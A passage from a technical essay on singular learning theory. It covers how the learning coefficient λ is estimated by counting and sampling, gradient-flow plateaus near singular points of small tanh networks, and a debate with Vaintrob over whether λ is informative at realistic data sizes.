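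The frozen plane contains no duplicate-unit line, because the first unit's outgoing weight varies along those lines. Sampling them requires varying all four weights, and the thresholds then have to be much smaller. One example is a cube that extends 0.1 to each side of (1, 1, 0, 2) on O1, where λ = 3/2. Near this point K is approximately a sum of three squares, with curvatures of about 0.88, 0.003 and 0.00006. At thresholds around 10⁻⁴, only the steepest direction limits the weights, and the slope is about ½. Around 10⁻⁶, the two steepest directions limit them, and the slope is about 1. The slope reaches 3/2 only below about 10⁻⁷, and at 10⁻⁸ only about four draws in a million have a loss below the threshold.

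The duplicate-unit line is even harder to check. Around (½, 1, ½, 1), in a cube of the same size, the slope stays near 1 down to about 10⁻⁹ and approaches the correct 5/4 only below 10⁻¹⁰, where fewer than one draw in a million is counted. Direct counting can therefore confirm 3/2 with some patience, but a casual experiment can't confirm 5/4.

### Sampling instead of counting

For larger networks, researchers replace uniform draws with a random walk that stays where the loss is low. The walk visits weights with probability proportional to e^(−tK), where K is the loss and t is a large number. If the volume of weights with loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the density of loss values along the walk is proportional to K^(λ−1) e^(−tK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so t times the average loss estimates λ.

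*The Local Learning Coefficient* makes this practical by replacing K with the average loss on n data points, minus its value at the starting weights w*. It sets t = n/ln n and adds a penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² that pulls the walk back towards w*. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, plus random noise. The paper checks the estimator on linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where the exact values are known from theory.

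The logarithm in the volume law biases the estimate of λ when the multiplicity m is greater than 1, because the average of tK is close to λ − (m − 1)/ln t. For n = 10,000, t is about 1,086 and ln t is 7.0. At the crossing (1, 1, 0, 0), where λ = 3/2 and m = 2, the estimate would therefore be about 1.36, slightly more than halfway from 3/2 to 5/4, the value on a duplicate-unit line.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the choice of t as a compromise. The bias falls only as 1/ln t, and a larger t also makes the walk move less, which raises the random error. If t is too small, the walk can leave the neighbourhood it was meant to measure. In the two-unit network, the walk could move along O1 to the crossing with D1 and continue onto a line with a lower λ.

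A strong pull toward the start prevents this but distorts the estimate. For a squared direction with curvature c, the pull reduces the contribution to the estimate from ½ to ½ · tc/(tc + γ). At (1, 1, 0, 2), with t = 1,086 and γ = 100, which keeps the weights within roughly 0.1 of the start, the three directions contribute 0.45, 0.015 and 0.0003, so the estimate is 0.47 instead of 1.5. Thresholds that are too large distort the estimate for the same reason, since a walk with t near 1,000 explores losses around 0.001. Weak curvatures of this kind may also explain part of the gap between 0.5 and 8 for the ReLU networks.

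Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that without known values it is hard to tell whether such a walk has run long enough, and that tuning its settings takes a lot of work. Their exact algorithm for polynomials in two weights provides test cases with known values. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples, without waiting for a walk to settle. Its method can measure the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss, so it also applies to weights far from a minimum.

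## Judging what the crossings change in training and with limited data

Bayesian inference weighs all the exact fits by the volume around them, while training follows one path through weight space and ends at one exact fit. The simplest model of training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights move downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss.

### Gradient flow around the cross

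Close to the cross, the loss of one tanh unit with the zero target is about a²b²/6. The loss ½a²b² has the same shape and gives the same paths, only three times faster. Its gradient flow is

a′ = −ab², b′ = −a²b

where the prime means the rate of change over time. It follows that a² and b² both fall at the rate 2a²b², so their difference D = a² − b² never changes. Each path is therefore part of a hyperbola, and the value of D at the start fixes where it ends. If D is positive, the path ends on the line b = 0 at distance √D from the origin. If D is negative, it ends on the line a = 0 at distance √(−D). Only paths with D = 0 reach the crossing.

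The flow can also be solved exactly. The derivative of b/a is −D times b/a, so b/a equals its starting value times e^(−Dt). The path from (1, 0.8) has D = 0.36 and converges to a = 0.6, b = 0. On the path from (1, 1), both weights equal 1/√(1 + 2t), so they shrink together toward zero.

| Time | Weights from (1, 0.8) | Loss | Weights from (1, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.8) | 0.32 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
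| 1 | (0.72, 0.40) | 0.043 | (0.58, 0.58) | 0.056 |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.013) | 0.00003 | (0.22, 0.22) | 0.001 |
| 100 | (0.60, 10⁻¹⁶) | 10⁻³³ | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.00001 |

The path that ends on a line converges exponentially, while the one that ends at the crossing slows down, and its loss falls only as 1/t². Paths with D close to zero look like the slow path until t is around 1/|D|, then turn off along one of the lines.

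Gradient flow rarely ends near the crossing. It ends within 0.1 of the origin when |D| is below 0.01, which happens for 3.5% of starts if the starting weights are uniform on the square between −1 and 1. The part of the cross within 0.1 of the origin makes up 10% of its length inside the square, so endpoints spread evenly along the cross would land there more often. By volume, however, 42% of the weights in the square with loss below 5 × 10⁻⁷ have both |a| and |b| below 0.1. The volume of low-loss weights can therefore be a misleading guide to where training ends, even in two dimensions.

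The start (1, 1) reaches the origin only because the simplified loss is symmetric in a and b. For the exact loss of the tanh unit, the quantity that stays constant along a path is a² − b² − b⁴/5, apart from terms in b⁶ and higher. The path from (1, 1) then ends on the line a = 0 at b ≈ 0.44, and a path starting at b = 1 reaches the crossing only if the outgoing weight a starts at about 1.095. The path from (1, 0.8) ends at a ≈ 0.53 instead of 0.6.

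Real training takes steps of finite size η. One step of gradient descent on ½a²b² multiplies D by 1 − η²a²b², so finite steps pull the path slightly towards the crossing. With η = 0.1, the start (1, 0.8) ends at a ≈ 0.59. The pull is proportional to a²b², so it fades as the loss falls, and it does not carry the path to the origin.

### What the crossing does when the target is not zero

The crossing affects training more when the weights there do not fit the target exactly. At the origin, both derivatives of the output are zero at every input, so the gradient of the loss is zero for any target. Elsewhere on the cross, one of the derivatives is nonzero, and training on a target such as tanh(x) immediately moves the weights off the line.

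The model abx with target x shows what happens next. Its loss is ⅙(ab − 1)², and the origin, with loss 1/6, is a saddle: the loss falls along the diagonal a = b and rises along a = −b. If both weights start at s, their product p = ab follows the equation p′ = ⅔p(1 − p), which describes an S-shaped curve in time. Half of the target's slope is in place when

t = 1.5 · ln((1 − s²)/s²)

The wait is 6.9 for s = 0.1 and 13.8 for s = 0.01, so every tenfold reduction in the starting weights adds 6.9. For s = 0.01, the loss has fallen by only 2% halfway through the wait, so someone watching only the loss would think training had finished. Weights that start with b = −a move to the saddle and stay there, although even the smallest disturbance is enough to make them leave.

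Such a long, nearly flat stretch in a training curve is called a plateau. Sampling methods can also give impossible estimates of λ on a plateau. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) points out that weights in the middle of training need not be a local minimum, so a random walk around them can have a lower average loss than its starting point. At the origin in this example, if the pull towards the start is twice the threshold below which the walk would escape, the usual estimate of λ is −1/3. A learning coefficient cannot be negative, and this number describes only how the loss responds at the scale of the walk.

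### Plateaus along the duplicate-unit lines

Two-unit networks have a second source of plateaus. When the target needs both units, the best fit with one unit is not exact, but splitting its outgoing weight between two identical units still gives a line of points with zero gradient. Near that line, separating the two incoming weights by a small gap h changes the function by a₁a₂h² times a fixed function, as it does near D1. Because the error is not zero here, the change in the loss is also proportional to a₁a₂h², and its sign depends on whether the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ have the same sign.

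For the target ½ tanh(0.9x) + ½ tanh(1.1x), points on the duplicate-unit line are saddles where the two outgoing weights have the same sign, because moving the incoming weights apart lowers the loss. Where the outgoing weights have opposite signs, such as about 2 and −1, moving the incoming weights apart raises the loss, so the points are local minima with a loss above zero. The change happens where one outgoing weight is zero, which is where the duplicate-unit line meets a line of silent-unit fits. Fukumizu and Amari proved that, in general, the local minima on such a line, if there are any, fill a segment of it.

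The weights escape the saddles slowly if the target's two units are similar. The gap h grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between the target's slopes, so halving that difference makes escape take about four times as long. Exact gradient flow never leaves the segments of local minima. Because the loss is constant along each segment, noisy gradients can let the weights drift along it and escape once they pass the point where one outgoing weight changes sign.

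For the target tanh(x), the loss rises only as h⁴ across the duplicate-unit lines, so gradient flow closes the gap as 1/√t and the loss falls as 1/t². This convergence is as slow as the approach to the origin in the table. It occurs at smooth points of W0, everywhere on D1 except where one unit is silent, so it is not evidence that the weights are near a crossing.

Researchers have studied these effects for over two decades, mostly in networks small enough to analyse completely. In a 2006 overview, Amari, Park and Ozeki attribute plateaus to the singular regions of weight space. They report that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, works well despite these regions. In *An Analysis on Negative Curvature Induced by Singularity in Multi-layer Neural-Network Learning* (2010), Mizutani and Dreyfus found that the matrix of second derivatives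 near such points tends to have both positive and negative eigenvalues. In their small examples, following a direction of negative curvature moved training past the plateaus.

Guo, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical Analysis near Singularities in RBF Networks*, simulated related networks whose hidden units respond to inputs near a centre. They attributed the plateaus mainly to units whose outgoing weight goes to zero, and found that overlapping units matter mostly when the inputs have few dimensions. These results do not establish how often large modern networks encounter such plateaus. The literature on plateaus grew out of information geometry, and Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, remarks that information geometry and singular learning theory have studied the same parameter spaces mostly using different terms.

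### λ for many units and a zero target

Limited data also raise the question of whether the exponents λ, which describe the volume at extremely small losses, are informative about the losses that a real data set can distinguish. The test case in this debate is a network of H tanh units with no biases and a target of zero.

The network's output is a power series in x whose coefficients are multiples of P₁, P₃, P₅ and so on, where P_j = a₁b₁^j + … + a_Hb_H^j. For the loss to be below ε, each of these sums must be below about √ε in absolute value. We can estimate the volume of such weights by letting the outgoing weights have any ordinary size and restricting every incoming weight to [−s, s].

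Choose a whole number k and set s so that s^(2k+1) = √ε. The sums from P_(2k+1) onwards are then small enough without further conditions. The box for the incoming weights has a volume proportional to s^H. Inside it, each of the k remaining sums P_j ranges up to about s^j, so only a fraction √ε/s^j of the box makes it small enough. The powers 1, 3, …, 2k − 1 add up to k², so the volume is proportional to s^(H − k²) · ε^(k/2), and its exponent is

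λ = k/2 + (H − k²)/(4k + 2) = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

The exponent is smallest when k is √H rounded down. Kurumadani's counting rule gives the same formula at the origin, with k as the number of items the budget covers in full. The rule is exact for one input.

| H | k | λ at the origin | λ at typical weights with all a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
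| 128 | 11 | 5.65 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |

For large H, λ is close to ½√H. The last column is H/2, because at typical weights with a = 0 the curves tanh(b₁x), …, tanh(b_Hx) are independent and the loss is comparable to a sum of H squares. With 128 units, λ differs by a factor of 11 between weights that all compute the zero function. The estimate leaves the outgoing weights at ordinary sizes, so λ is already this low on the zero-input branch, where b = 0 and a can be anything, and the crossing of the branches is not what makes it small.

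Even where λ is exactly 64, a sampling method would not recover that value. At a = 0, with 128 incoming weights spread evenly over [−1, 1] and inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives are about 12, 0.004 and 0.000002. With 10,000 data points, a typical estimator detects only the first two.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) sets up this comparison for networks where the algebra is too hard to carry out. The networks have three inputs and either ReLU or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU), and their target is zero. The experiment uses several weight settings that compute zero because the last hidden layer outputs only zeros. At each setting, it computes the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix and estimates λ with a 2,500-step random walk, discarding the first 750 steps.

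### The objection from limited data

Dmitry Vaintrob's 2026 LessWrong post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that singularities do not explain the values of λ that researchers measure in practice. (SLT is singular learning theory.) His example is a tanh network with 128 units, no biases, normally distributed inputs and a zero target. He exempts very small models, of up to about 20 weights, and some highly symmetric tasks on linear and quadratic networks. The two-unit network has four weights, so it is exempt.

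For normally distributed inputs, the Hermite polynomials, one for each degree, replace the powers x, x³, x⁵. They are uncorrelated with each other, so the average squared output is a sum of separate contributions, or modes, and only odd degrees occur. For incoming weights up to 1, the squared size of the degree-d mode falls roughly as e^(−π√d). The π comes from the poles of tanh nearest to the real line, at ±iπ/2.

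A data set of n points cannot detect a mode whose squared size is well below 1/n. The modes it can detect have degrees up to about (ln n/π)², half of them odd, and each adds at most about ½ to the λ that an estimator measures. So the measured value is at most around

¼ · (ln n/π)²

which is 2.1 for n = 10,000. Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64, half the width. On this count, the measured value could not reach 64 before n is about 10²², and he concludes that the singular structure shows up only at data sizes larger than the visible universe.

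Vaintrob also ran a sampling experiment on the network at a range of temperatures, which stand in for different values of n. The measured λ grew as the square of ln n. If that holds, the penalty in the evidence for not knowing the weights grows as the cube of ln n instead of in proportion to ln n. At n = 10,000, integrating the upper estimate above gives a penalty of 6.6, compared with 52 for a constant λ of 5.65 and 589 for a constant λ of 64. Vaintrob says that he cannot prove the quadratic growth, and that sampling at low temperatures is finicky, so the experiment may be flawed.

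The post's figure of 64 for λ is wrong. Setting all outgoing weights to zero shows that λ is at most 64, and the post mentions other degenerate families of weights but treats them as too weak to lower the value. Benjamin Gerraty replied in the comments that this argument gives only an upper bound and that the true value is much lower. Vaintrob agreed, saying that he had remembered the coefficient as half the width and that Watanabe had pointed out the same error by email. He added that he had since worked out a rough lower bound of the same order as the known upper bound.

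The corrected value changes the numbers a great deal. The formula for λ counts the modes of degree 1, 3, …, 21 and a fraction of the one of degree 23. For normally distributed inputs, these modes can start to become detectable at an n of a few million, which is not astronomical. This rough estimate is a minimum, is accurate only to within a few powers of ten, and ignores that many units can add up to a larger mode.

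Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, because the penalty stays far below its predicted value until n is very large. The corrected formula supports this for wider networks. Since λ grows as ½√H, the number of data points needed grows as e^(π√2 · H^(1/4)), whereas with λ = H/2 it would grow as e^(π√(2H)). For 10,000 units, the corrected estimate is about 10¹⁹ data points.

The input distribution matters as much as the width. With inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the matching polynomials are the Legendre polynomials, and for tanh(x) the squared size of each odd mode is roughly 140 to 200 times smaller than the previous one's. The cubic mode has a squared size of 0.0012, so one or two thousand data points are enough to detect it, and the λ of 2/3 for two units begins to apply. The mode of degree 21 has a squared size of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so no data set is large enough to reach the limiting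 λ for 128 units on these inputs. The post was right about this, though its λ was wrong. This holds for incoming weights up to about 1, since larger weights make the modes decay more slowly.

Gerraty accepted, without doing the mathematics, that the argument holds for tanh, but he objected to the claim that it generalises, because it needs λ to grow with the width. In a linear network with one hidden layer, λ stops growing once the network is wide enough, so the amount of data needed stops growing too. He cited theorems of Aoyagi for this case and for ReLU units. With one input, one output and a zero target, a linear network computes (a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)x, which has a single mode, so λ is ½ for every H. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that activations whose power series has few terms behave similarly. If only the powers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on occurred, the counting rule would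 give a λ of at most 3.4 for 128 units.

### Targets that are only nearly zero

In an earlier note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob makes a second objection that does not depend on the value of λ. The theory's limit describes a singularity only if the singularity is exact at infinite data, and almost any small change to the loss removes it.

The smallest example is the model abx with target cx, whose exact fits form a cross only when c = 0. The loss is ⅙(ab − c)², so it takes about 6/c² data points to distinguish the target from zero, or 60,000 when c = 0.01. Below this number, the volume of good weights has a factor of ln n, as it does around a cross. Above it, the logarithm stops growing at about ln(1/c) = 4.6, and the multiplicity is 1, as for a smooth curve. The crossing therefore matters here at small and moderate n but disappears in the limit of unlimited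 data.

This case understates the objection, because a single small number c gives a single clean change of regime. Vaintrob's example has many such numbers. When a two-layer linear network has to reproduce a matrix M, the answer depends on the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches perpendicular directions, and each has the same role as c. The theory applies if some singular values are exactly zero and n is well above the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one.

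Vaintrob describes the bulk of the singular values in trained networks' weight matrices as following a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. There is no gap between large and negligible values, so at any n some are close to the smallest size the data can detect. He says that treating the small values as zero therefore gives the wrong growth rate for the evidence penalty as n increases, but his note leaves out most of the calculation.

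Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns addition modulo a number. Mean field theory, an approach from physics that treats the units as independent draws from one distribution, predicts this network's evidence penalty to leading order. The predicted penalty is a fixed amount per unit, given by a numerical integral over that distribution. This amount need not be rational, whereas λ for an analytic loss always is. He accepts the measurements that researchers make with λ estimators as well-grounded at a finite scale, but objects to reading them as properties of a singularity.
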